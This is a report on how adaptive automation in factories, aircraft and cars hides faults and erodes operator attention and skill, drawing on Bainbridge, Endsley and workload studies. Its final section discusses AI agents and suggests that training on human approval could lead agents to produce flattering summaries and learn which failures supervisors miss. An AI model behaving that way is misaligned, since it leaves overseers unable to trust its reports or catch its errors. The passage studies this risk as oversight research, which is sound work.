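Geisberger and Broy use car brakes to show how such dependencies build up. Each version does more than the one before and has more ways to fail. The anti-lock system of 1978 dealt with wheel speed and braking force. Electronic stability control, from 1995, also influenced steering. A system introduced in 2003 detected obstacles and braked by itself, and the next step was braking in response to messages from cars further ahead. This works only if the car in front reports the hazard correctly, the message arrives, and the car behind stops properly.

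Such systems can still be built. Törngren and Grogan accepted that the best engineering practice of 2018 could manage the complexity of its day, though with rules of thumb and at questionable cost. They found that engineers lacked a theory that covers all aspects of a combined system together, such as timing, safety and cost, even when its parts rearrange themselves while running.

### Static, dynamic and perceived complexity

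"Complexity" has several meanings in this field, and a plant can be complex in one sense and simple in another. Dhiman, Plewe and Röcker, in *Addressing Uncertainties in Complex Manufacturing Environments*, bring together three of them from earlier research:

- Static complexity lies in the structure, meaning the variety of the parts, the pattern of connections and the strength of their effects on each other.
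- Dynamic complexity is the unpredictability of the system's behaviour over a period.
- Perceived complexity is what a particular person has to cope with. It also depends on the task, the person's knowledge and training, and the way the company organises the work.

The number of possible states shows how large static complexity can be. If a line has 12 stations, and each can be off, warming up, running, waiting, cleaning or in a fault state, the line has 6¹² joint states, or about 2.2 billion. A tester who checked one state every second, day and night, would need 69 years. A thirteenth station would raise the number of states to 13 billion.

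A machine's modes are simplifications. Dhiman and colleagues give the example of a switch, which from outside has two states, on and off. An engineer who looks closer finds a voltage that is either 5 or 0 and a metal contact that is either closed or open. Two of the four possible combinations match neither "on" nor "off" as the designer meant them. An operator who knows only the simple description will see those two as a malfunction with no obvious cause.

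The count exaggerates the problem, though, because most of the 2.2 billion states hardly ever occur. A fairer measure takes account of how often each one does. Freund (2022), in *Development of a Strategic Complexity Management Framework for Industrial Systems*, a doctoral thesis, includes information theory among the methods for assessing complexity in manufacturing. Its basic measure is the entropy that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948:

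H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of finding the system in state i. Entropy is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the system's state. If all 6 modes are equally likely and the stations are independent, the line has an entropy of 31 bits, which corresponds to the full 2.2 billion states.

If each station instead spends 90 percent of its time running and 2 percent in each of the other modes, the entropy is 0.70 bits per station and 8.4 bits for the line, the same as for a system with only about 340 equally likely states. An experienced operator may well have memorized how such a line behaves.

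If a planning program switches the stations between modes more freely to save energy, so that each runs half the time and spends 10 percent of the time in each other mode, the entropy rises to 25.9 bits, equivalent to about 64 million states. The line still has the same stations and modes, but an operator who learned it last year has lost most of what made it familiar.

Entropy leaves out the order of events and the memory inside the controllers. For example, two ovens can both read 200 degrees while one's controller is compensating for a leaking seal. If a mechanic repairs the seal, that oven overheats until the controller's running total of past errors has shrunk. The same reading can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on what happened earlier.

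Perceived complexity can rise or fall while the machinery stays the same. The same line presents different difficulties to a night-shift operator who has to keep 12 stations moving and a technician who has come to replace one motor. Dhiman and colleagues describe how the flow of information also changes perceived complexity. An operator can have too little information while the automation handles most events out of sight, then far too much when the automation fails and everything it was handling appears on the screen at once, typically as a flood of alarms. Their framework is conceptual, and they did not test it in a factory, but it does explain why the number of parts and modes is a poor measure of how hard a plant is to run.

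An entry on *Context, Foundations and Impact of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a website hosted by the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that engineers will no longer be able to foresee everything that might go wrong, so they will increasingly have to manage risks while the system runs. It adds that extra protective mechanisms may make the system more complex.

### How automatic compensation hides faults

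A good controller keeps its target steady even when something is slowly breaking. The leaking door seal was a small example, but the full course of such a fault is easier to follow in a heater that gets dirty.

Suppose that a heater needs 50 percent of its power to hold the air at 200 degrees when it is clean, and that dirt takes one percentage point off its efficiency each day. The controller makes up for the loss:

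power = 50 / (1 − days / 100) percent

If the hall is at 20 degrees and heat loss is proportional to the difference between the air and the hall, the heater behaves like this:

| Day | Efficiency compared with clean | Power | Air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 200 °C |
| 20 | 80% | 63% | 200 °C |
| 40 | 60% | 83% | 200 °C |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 200 °C |
| 55 | 45% | 100% | 182 °C |
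| 60 | 40% | 100% | 164 °C |

For 50 days the temperature display shows no sign of trouble. Then the heater reaches full power, and the temperature falls by 3.6 degrees every day. Someone who watches only the temperature would think a healthy heater had suddenly failed on day 51, and would naturally look for a cause on day 50.

The heater was already in a worse state long before then. Suppose a cold batch needs an extra 20 percent of the clean heater's full output, which brings the total needed to 70 percent. On day 20 the heater can still deliver 80 percent, so the temperature holds. On day 40 it can deliver only 60 percent, so the same batch lowers the temperature. An operator would probably blame the batch rather than the heater.

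The power reading would have revealed this weeks earlier. An adaptive system can remove even that clue, because it has more than one way to compensate. Suppose the program that moved work between the two paint ovens also manages this heater, and shifts part of its load elsewhere as soon as its power passes 70 percent, which happens on day 29. The heater's power then drops, and the only remaining sign of the dirt is that another machine is busier than usual.

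A real accident followed the same course within minutes. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the left to hold the wings steady. The autopilot could move only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, not the rudder on the tail, which pilots are supposed to use first when an engine fails.

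The figures from the flight recorder are in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
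| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The bank hardly changed for more than a minute while the autopilot increased its correction to the limit. The captain, busy with the dead engine and the falling airspeed, switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds, removing the correction that had been holding the right wing up. The aircraft rolled almost all the way round and dived into cloud. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet, after falling some 31,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

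The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. The recorder data support much of this. From 10:13:58 onwards, the captain's attitude display showed a growing bank to the right, so the autopilot hid very little in the last 50 seconds. Even before that, the wheel was plainly turned to one side. In its training manual, Boeing told pilots who lost an engine while on autopilot to adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly central, and to hold the controls firmly when they disconnected the autopilot.

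The autopilot on Flight 006 was an ordinary controller, not a self-tuning or learned one. Factories have therefore had this problem since they first used thermostats. For both the heater and the aircraft, the most useful reading is how much correction the controller is applying and how much it has left. It is also the reading people have least reason to check while the temperature or the wings are steady.

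### Mode confusion and shared control

The crew of Flight 006 knew the autopilot was on, but people can also be wrong about a machine's state, which is called mode confusion. Geisberger and Broy define it broadly, as a complete or partial mismatch between the user's assessment of the system's situation, status, actions and options and the real ones. They warn that it can lead to dangerous operating errors.

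The German sociologist Johannes Weyer gives the example of a car's windscreen wiper. On an old car, the position of the lever tells the driver whether the wiper is on. With a rain sensor, a motionless wiper may be off, or it may be on but not have detected enough water. In the model Weyer described, switching off the ignition also switched off the wiper unit, which did not store its setting. When the driver started the car again, the lever was still at "on", but the wiper stayed off until the driver moved the lever to "off" and back.

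This is an anecdote about one badly designed wiper, and a later model could easily correct the fault. But it shows that even a simple program between the lever and the motor can allow the driver's command, the machine's state and its visible behaviour to differ from one another.

A motionless robot may be off, waiting for a part, or paused by a program that saves energy during breaks, like the one proposed for the car-body line. A technician who thinks the robot is off when it is only paused may reach into its working area just before the program restarts it. This is one reason factories require people to isolate even a motionless machine from its power supply before working on it.

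Geisberger and Broy treat mode confusion as part of the problem of shared control between a person and a machine. Flight 006 is also an example of shared control. When the captain turned a selector to start his descent, the autopilot stopped holding the altitude but kept steering the course. For a short time, he adjusted the nose by hand through the autopilot while it controlled the roll.

An arrangement like this works only if the person and the system act on the same picture of the situation. The person has to know what the system is doing and what it can still do. The system needs some measure of what the person intends and is able to do. Geisberger and Broy regard this as unsolved, since people's goals can change suddenly and sensors detect them poorly. Pilots are specially trained for critical situations, but most of the people in the agenda's scenarios, such as car drivers and wheelchair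 users, are not. Factory operators fall in between, because their training covers the plant only as it was when they took the course.

Assistance functions that are harmless alone can also confuse people when combined. Geisberger and Broy describe drivers stressed by uncoordinated messages and warnings that together give a contradictory picture of the road. The same could happen to an operator whose oven, conveyor and energy manager come from three suppliers.

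In one of the agenda's scenarios, a car makes an emergency stop because sensors in the road signs and in a child's clothing have reported a child running into the street. The driver, Ms Müller, takes no part in the decision. The agenda itself raises the possibility that someone may only have thrown a jacket into the road, or that she might have seen that it was better to swerve. She cannot see the cause of the stop from the driver's seat, so she cannot check it or learn from it when to expect another.

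### Weyer's comparison of people, ordinary machines and smart machines

People's experience of dealing with each other's unpredictability does not carry over to smart machines. A comparison by Weyer, which Geisberger and Broy reproduce, explains why. Other people behave regularly, and we regard them as able to act independently. Conventional machines are completely predictable, and we do not think of them as acting. Advanced technology is unpredictable and irregular, and we credit it with some ability to act.

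A forklift driver who meets a colleague at a crossing in the hall can rely on custom, eye contact and their shared wish to avoid a collision. At a level crossing with a barrier, the driver can rely on the mechanism. A self-driving transport vehicle may be as predictable as the barrier for weeks, then take another route because the order in which it carries parts has changed. It follows objectives that engineers set during design, not the rules that the driver has learned from living among people.

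Weyer's categories divide machines too sharply. Conventional machines are not completely predictable, as the timing faults Lee described show, and some adaptive machines follow their rules closely enough for a patient observer to work them out. The self-tuning heater's gain, for example, depends on a single estimate. Still, the comparison points to a real difficulty: people do not know which kind of expectation to apply.

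Weyer (2005), in *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems*, goes further and argues that smart surroundings can prevent people from learning. His example is a drive home from work. One day the electronic speed limit outside a kindergarten is 40 kilometres per hour, and further on the car's screen offers a good pizza. The next day the car slows to 30, for a reason the driver does not know, and there is no pizza. People normally learn by acting on what they know, failing, and correcting their knowledge. If the surroundings have changed by the next attempt, the correction is useless. Systems that intervene early to prevent failure also hinder learning, because the person never finds out what would have gone wrong.

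This was a thought experiment, and a plant operator is better placed than Weyer's driver because the plant keeps records and colleagues can compare notes. Predictability probably depends on how fast the system changes compared with how fast people learn. An operator can keep up with a gain that drifts over six months. If the gain changes every hour, the operator has to know the rule by which it changes, because last week's experience no longer matches how the oven behaves.

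### Learned controllers and software updates

If a machine learned its rule through training, engineers may not be able to know what the rule is. The oven's proportional-integral controller contains two numbers, and an engineer can explain what each does. A small neural network with ten inputs, two layers of 64 units and two outputs contains 4,994 numbers, and few of them correspond to anything an engineer could name.

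Even an opaque neural network gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs, once its training has ended. In principle, testers could therefore map its behaviour by trying every case in a simulator. Two inputs with 100 possible values each would require 10,000 trials, but ten inputs with only 10 values each would require ten billion. Testers therefore have to choose samples, and they may miss unusual behaviour in the cases they leave out.

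Törngren and Grogan list this black-box behaviour among the limits of existing engineering methods, along with the cost of verifying such systems and their reliability on data outside the training set. Reliability outside the training set affects an operator most directly. If the paint oven drops to 170 degrees for the first time, anybody can work out in advance that the proportional rule will call for 4 × 30 = 120 percent, which in practice means full power. If a learned controller was never trained on temperatures below 185, its response at 170 has to be found by testing.

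The long field test on the distillation column is good evidence of how the system behaves under the conditions that occurred during the test, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave if a pump failed or a new raw material were introduced.

Machines can be hard to understand even when they do not learn. In the 2012 study, Geisberger and Broy quote an expert view that pilots understand their aircraft only superficially and that hardly anyone still knows the control software in depth. People had written that software line by line. Someone with enough time can find the reason for a particular action by reading such a program, but not by reading the numbers in a trained network.

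Even a machine that follows fixed rules can behave differently after a software update. Törngren and Grogan point to the spread of DevOps, in which developers release new versions continuously and use data from running systems to decide what to change. When this practice is applied to machinery, parts of a plant behave differently from one month to the next, and somebody has to check during operation that they still work properly together.

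Suppose an update averages the oven's temperature readings over the last ten seconds, which makes the display steadier. When the air is warming by half a degree per second, the average runs about five seconds behind, so the controller works with a figure about 2.5 degrees too low and turns the heat down too late. The oven now overshoots at the point in the cycle where an operator used to open the door. If the supplier updated every oven on the same night, there is no unchanged one to compare it with.

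The aircraft manufacturer in Lee's example stockpiled identical microprocessors to avoid this kind of change. A networked factory cannot avoid change this way, partly because its components age at different speeds. Geisberger and Broy observe that the software on phones and computers changes almost weekly, while large engineering products remain in service for decades. They also describe a feedback effect in which a new function changes how people use a system, and their new habits create a need for further functions.

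### When adaptation makes a plant easier to predict

Adaptation can also help operators. A system that absorbs some disturbances leaves fewer for them to handle, so they can concentrate on the rest. Telephone networks have long redirected traffic around failed sections automatically, and few people would want to go back to doing it by hand. Although Geisberger and Broy worry about confused drivers, they credit embedded systems with a large share of the long fall in road casualties. The learned controller on the distillation column also left its operators with fewer disturbances to handle.

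Adaptation can even keep an operator's existing knowledge accurate. After its elements had worn, the self-tuning heater still corrected temperature errors as quickly as before. The adaptive controller therefore makes the temperature easier for an operator to predict, although it makes the power harder to predict.

The variation has only moved from the temperature to the power and the gain. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems that Freund also draws on, explains why. A regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Keeping the temperature steady therefore requires the power to be free to vary, and a wider range of disturbances requires a wider range of power levels.

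The simplification holds while the operator's decisions depend on the steady quantity and the regulator still has room to respond. It is most reliable for disturbances that come and go, such as an open door, because the regulator's reserve recovers each time. Dirt, wear and leaks use up the reserve, so the operator needs to see how much remains, as with the heater during its 50 quiet days. The response must also not affect other machines. An oven that corrects its temperature by drawing more power helps its operator, but not if two other ovens are adjusting themselves to the same electricity supply.

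A controller also needs accurate measurements. If its thermometer is loose, like the one in the self-tuning heater, it will hold the wrong temperature as steadily as the right one.

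## How operators lose attention, skill and time to intervene

A display showing how much more a controller can correct helps only if the operator is looking at it, understands it and has time to act. Automation can make all three less likely. As a result, people who have only been monitoring an automatic system do worse when they have to take over than people who were controlling it all along. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

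### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Most later work on the problem starts from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people expect.

Bainbridge begins with the designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes become operating problems. They also leave operators with whatever they could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". *Towards a New Mindset for Interaction Design* (2022), a paper from a Fraunhofer research institute in Dresden, describes a design mistake in aviation. When a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in 1993 in a crosswind on a wet runway, the automatic braking system did not detect that the aircraft was on the ground, and the design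 did not let the pilots override it. The aircraft crashed although every component had worked as intended.

The operator's two main remaining tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it swing around the target. On the simpler heater described earlier, each percent of extra power raises the air temperature by 2 °C, so a practised operator who finds it 10 °C too cold adds 5 percent and waits. Someone out of practice might add 5 percent, see no change within a minute, add another 5 percent and end up 10 °C too hot. That person then has to work out whether the heater is faulty or the correction was wrong. Something has usually gone wrong when a person takes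 over, so the job then needs more skill than normal.

Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The distillation column that Yokogawa automated could have the same problem. The veterans who judged the controller's instructions before it went live knew the column from setting its valves by hand, and their successors will not have that experience.

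An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, including what it is about to do, and this takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no time to prepare this way.

Bainbridge thought watching a process was harder than it sounds. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a crash in which nobody did. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats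 wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic warning, which failed, and did not check the settings by hand. Only one person on board survived. Making operators keep a written log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The last step of Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to adaptive systems. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, then asks a person to check them. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis even for that. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An operator checking a predictive controller that solves a 30-step problem every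 minute is in this position.

She also wrote that the job is boring but carries great responsibility, and that it gives people no chance to acquire the skills this responsibility demands. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Vigilance and overreliance

Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from experiments by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, published in the late 1940s and in 1950. In the best known, people watched a pointer move round a plain dial in small steps for up to two hours and responded whenever it made a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. They still caught most of them, so "impossible" is too strong, but even occasional misses are a serious problem in a plant where the operator must catch one rare fault in a month.

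Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested another cause of missed faults, overreliance on automation. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

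After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those using automation with variable reliability. But when monitoring the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both cases.

This second result complicates Bainbridge's account. The participants could monitor the automation for half an hour, at least when malfunctions were fairly frequent, but they stopped monitoring it properly when they had other work to attend to and the automation seemed to behave consistently. This is a fairly sensible way to divide attention, and it causes problems only when the automation fails. Telling operators to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to help much if they have several machines to run.

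The Fraunhofer paper describes a similar habit on a line that wraps chocolate bars. An assistance system there analyses machine data and displays instructions for clearing a fault. Operators often follow these and remove the jammed bars, but the cause, such as a badly placed guide rail, remains and stops the line again. To check the instructions, they would have to examine the line, form their own view of the fault and predict what each remedy would do, which is the effort the instructions are meant to save. This is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automatic suggestion over one's own search for information, and it does no harm while the suggestions are right.

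### Taking over after a failure

The best-known experiment on taking over comes from Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored knowledge. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises the five levels of automation that they distinguished:

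1. None: the person decides and acts.
2. Decision support: the system makes a suggestion and the person decides.
3. Consensual AI: the system decides and acts if the person agrees.
4. Monitored AI: the system decides and acts unless the person vetoes it.
5. Full automation: the system decides and acts alone.

At the third level the person is in the loop, and at the fourth on the loop.

When the expert system failed, participants who had been working with automation took longer to make decisions. This delay was associated with low situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Participants who had kept more control lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that participants had shifted from actively working out the situation to passively receiving information about it.

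In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues expressed these results as rank correlations. A value of −1 means that the quantity measured always falls as automation increases, and +1 means that it always rises. For this experiment, the value was −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure, and 0 for workload. The participants therefore lost awareness without their work becoming easier.

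Kaber and Endsley split a task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation according to whether the person, the computer or both performed each function. Thirty students played a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for those that reached the centre, and there were always more than they could eliminate. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times for a minute each, and the students had to work by hand. In the other two, the screen froze three times and the students answered questions about what was happening.

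The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together. But Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that having the computer carry out decisions helped only while the automation worked, and made recovery harder when it failed.

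In the meta-analysis, situation awareness in that experiment rose with the degree of automation (+0.60), and so did workload (+0.80). The correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was almost exactly zero. The experiment therefore does not support a simple rule that more automation means less awareness. Which functions the computer takes over apparently matters, as well as how many.

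The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, not all of which measured everything:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, automation improves performance when it works and worsens it when it fails, but the harm from failures is less consistent than people often suggest. Of the nine experiments on failure, five found that more automation made performance worse, three found almost no relationship and one found an improvement.

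Onnasch and colleagues also separately analysed six experiments comparing automation that helps people understand a situation with automation that also chooses what to do. In this analysis, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, and they concluded that the risk rises sharply once the system starts to select actions. This conclusion has become an influential design rule. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, according to the results they list. The rule makes sense because people who choose actions have to keep thinking about the process, but two experiments are weak evidence for it.

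Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, and they practised for hours at most. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex work. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should study complex settings directly and derive design principles from the findings. The objection is reasonable for a chemical plant, where operators know the process from years of work and several people share a control room. But it doesn't show that those operators are immune to the same effects, and a laboratory session can't show whether skill fades over ten years.

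Recent evidence from driving, where partial automation is now common, is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Earlier studies also disagreed on whether drivers looked away from the road more often.

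### Twenty cells and one operator

Companies often use automation to put one person in charge of more machines. Suppose an operator looks after 20 production cells, which are small groups of machines that each do one job. Each cell needs help once every two hours, and each problem takes 8 minutes to fix. The demand on the operator is

20 cells × 0.5 calls per hour × 8 minutes = 80 minutes of attention per hour

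The cells make 10 calls an hour, which would take 80 minutes to answer at 8 minutes each. An operator who never pauses can answer only 7.5. If a cell stops until somebody fixes it and then runs for another two hours, the line eventually settles into a pattern in which each cell waits 32 minutes for a fix that takes 8. The operator is then busy every minute and has no time to watch the cells that are still running.

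Fifteen cells would fill the hour exactly, but that is too many as well, because problems don't arrive at regular intervals. If calls come at random at a steady average rate, the average wait for help is

wait = 8 × u / (2 × (1 − u)) minutes

where u is the share of the operator's time that the calls take up.

| Cells | Attention needed per hour | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
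| 10 | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 48 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 56 minutes | 56 minutes |

Going from 12 cells to 14 adds 8 minutes of work an hour but more than triples the wait. The formula slightly overestimates the longest waits, because a stopped cell cannot generate another call. A manager who sees the operator idle for 12 minutes an hour might well add the two cells.

Better automation does not necessarily relieve the operator. If each cell improves until it needs help only once in eight hours, the time an operator spends on 20 cells falls to 20 minutes an hour, and the company may decide that the same person can run 40. The operator then deals with each cell about once a shift and knows each one less well. Most of the time the operator also has other cells to attend to, and Parasuraman's participants stopped checking the automation when they had other tasks to attend to.

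The calculation counts every minute of attention equally, although some tasks are more demanding than others. Ma, Monfared and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Cognitive Workload Using Physiological Measurements*, asked 25 people to assemble a Wankel engine in three stages of different complexity, and got usable data from 17. Indices calculated from pupil size and heart rate differed significantly between rest and the three levels of complexity. The six experts seemed to be under less strain than the eleven others, but the sample was too small to confirm it. The task was hands-on assembly, so the study is weak evidence about watching screens, and Ma and colleagues consider it unclear how mental workload affects performance in manufacturing. Still, 40 minutes of difficult diagnosis would probably leave an operator with less attention to spare than 40 minutes of refilling a glue dispenser.

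### Four minutes to act

An operator with a free hour can still be too late. Suppose the pressure in a reactor starts to rise and the plant trips, meaning that it shuts itself down automatically, after 4 minutes. The operator needs the following time:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the rise | 1 minute |
| Diagnose the cause | 3 minutes |
| Decide what to do | 0.5 minutes |
| Act, and wait for the action to take effect | 1 minute |
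| Total | 5.5 minutes |

The operator would need another 90 seconds to prevent the trip. An alarm that cuts the first step from 60 seconds to 6 still leaves the operator 36 seconds late. Diagnosis takes most of the time and depends more than any other step on an up-to-date picture of the plant. If the alarm sounds while the operator is spending 8 minutes fixing something else, the chance to prevent the trip is gone before diagnosis begins.

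Operators on the chocolate line have a similar deadline. While the wrapping machine is stopped, a buffer stores the bars that keep arriving, and once it is full, the rest of production may have to stop too. An operator who has been following the line may already suspect the guide rail, but one who hasn't must first check the position of the bars, the dirt on the machine and the level of the buffer while the buffer keeps filling.

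Bainbridge based the choice between manual and automatic shutdown on the speed of the process. Operators can shut it down manually if it can safely run for several minutes while someone works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, they can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them, but this takes frequent training on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the company should not build the process.

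A company that counts on human intervention has to know how long the plant takes to trip and how long operators take to intervene. It has to measure the operators' time on an ordinary night shift with other alarms active, because a trained volunteer who is expecting the fault will be faster. It also needs to know how much that time varies. If the plant trips after 4 minutes and operators take 3.5 minutes on average, but a quarter of them take more than 4, the plant will trip in about one case in four.

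### Whether automation prevents more errors than it causes

One objection is that people make more mistakes when they control things by hand. The meta-analysis supports this, since its strongest average effect was the improvement in normal running. According to Yokogawa's figures, the learned controller on the distillation column also outperformed manual control. In aviation, Casner (2019) credits cockpit automation with helping pilots avoid many common kinds of crash, although it also introduced new kinds.

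Whether automation is worth the loss of operator skill depends on how often it fails and how much a failure costs. Suppose a manually run line has 12 upsets a year at 5,000 euros each, or 60,000 euros in total. With automation it has 2 upsets a year, costing 10,000. Once every five years the automation fails, and because the operator is out of practice this costs 100,000 euros, or 20,000 a year on average. The total is then 30,000 a year, half of what it was, even though the operator has become worse at the job. If the failure cost 500,000 euros, for example because it damaged a reactor, the total would be 110,000 a year and the company would have done better without the automation.

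But a company doesn't have to choose between these two arrangements. In the first case, if 5,000 euros of training a year kept the operator good enough to limit the failure to 40,000, the annual total would be 23,000, less than under either of them. Bainbridge took more or less this position. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anybody to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, and she did not propose a return to manual control. Casner's history of the cockpit also emphasises a concerted effort to educate pilots.

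Real companies seldom have the numbers for such a calculation. Bainbridge reported that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, because the figures were hard to interpret and some types of error were more likely to be reported than others. Operators' successes are even harder to count. When someone notices an odd noise and slows a conveyor before anything fails, nobody writes a report. A factory's records therefore tend to show how often its operators failed, but leave out the times they kept the automation working.

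### What research on Industry 4.0 has left out

*Exploring the status of the human operator in Industry 4.0* (Cunha, Silva and Maggioli, 2022) found that research on operators in the new factories still focused mainly on the technology. The review covered 77 papers published since 2015 and indexed in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. It listed 41 papers under the technology and its introduction, and 11 under risks and effects on health, with some papers counted under more than one heading. Four papers described Industry 4.0 settings or smart factories without mentioning the workers.

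Descriptions of the operator, where they did appear, were vague and flattering. One influential scheme defines seven types of "Operator 4.0" by their equipment. A worker in an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, is a "super-strength operator", and one with sensors that track vital signs is a "healthy operator". Cunha and colleagues argue that much of the literature assumes a skilled, fit person of no particular gender who is always available, never tired, and able to solve any problem the automation cannot. They compare this person to an "adjustment variable", a quantity engineers can set to whatever makes the system work. This operator is left with the same arbitrary collection of tasks that Bainbridge described 39 years earlier.

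The review found several gaps:

- Few studies looked at effects on health in real workplaces, especially psychological ones such as anxiety, isolation, pressure to keep up with a robot, and closer monitoring by managers.
- Research on mental workload concentrated on performance and human error. It left open whether a factory would ever stop work because the load was harming somebody.
- Studies of training were mostly demonstrations, and often ignored what workers already knew.
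- Hardly anyone asked how the changes affect women and men differently, or what they mean for an ageing workforce.

One study interviewed 15 workers and 20 decision-makers at ten companies that had recently introduced digital technology. Workers worried about causing errors or breaking the new equipment, which was unfamiliar and, they knew, expensive. This fear could affect oversight because someone who is afraid of breaking a machine may hesitate to stop it, but the study did not test this.

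The review has limits. It used one database and, where it found enough articles, only those classed as social science. This should have favoured papers about people, which makes the neglect more striking, but it may also have excluded studies of operators in engineering journals. Many of the technologies had only reached trials by 2021. The three authors work in a tradition that studies what people actually do on the job, so they judged papers partly by how closely they had observed this, a standard that even a good simulator experiment would not meet.

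### AI agents that ask for approval

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi applied Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent gradually weakens the attention, judgement and expertise needed to supervise it.

Agents produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than a person can read them. The person supervising an agent is usually also using it to finish a job. Agents that stop to ask permission cause approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced software developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

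Keeping a person in the loop, so that nothing happens without approval, has less advantage over giving the operator only a veto when the operator lacks time to check each proposal. Suppose an agent proposes 60 set-point changes in an eight-hour shift, and each takes 4 minutes to check properly. The checks would fill half the shift. An operator who instead approves each change after ten seconds spends 10 minutes on them in total. The log then shows 60 human decisions, but the plant runs much as it would if the agent acted alone.

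Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's controllers did not pose, because PID controllers are not trained on human approval. Developers often train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of the results. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make supervisors even less careful. An agent may also learn which failures people tend to miss. This feedback loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

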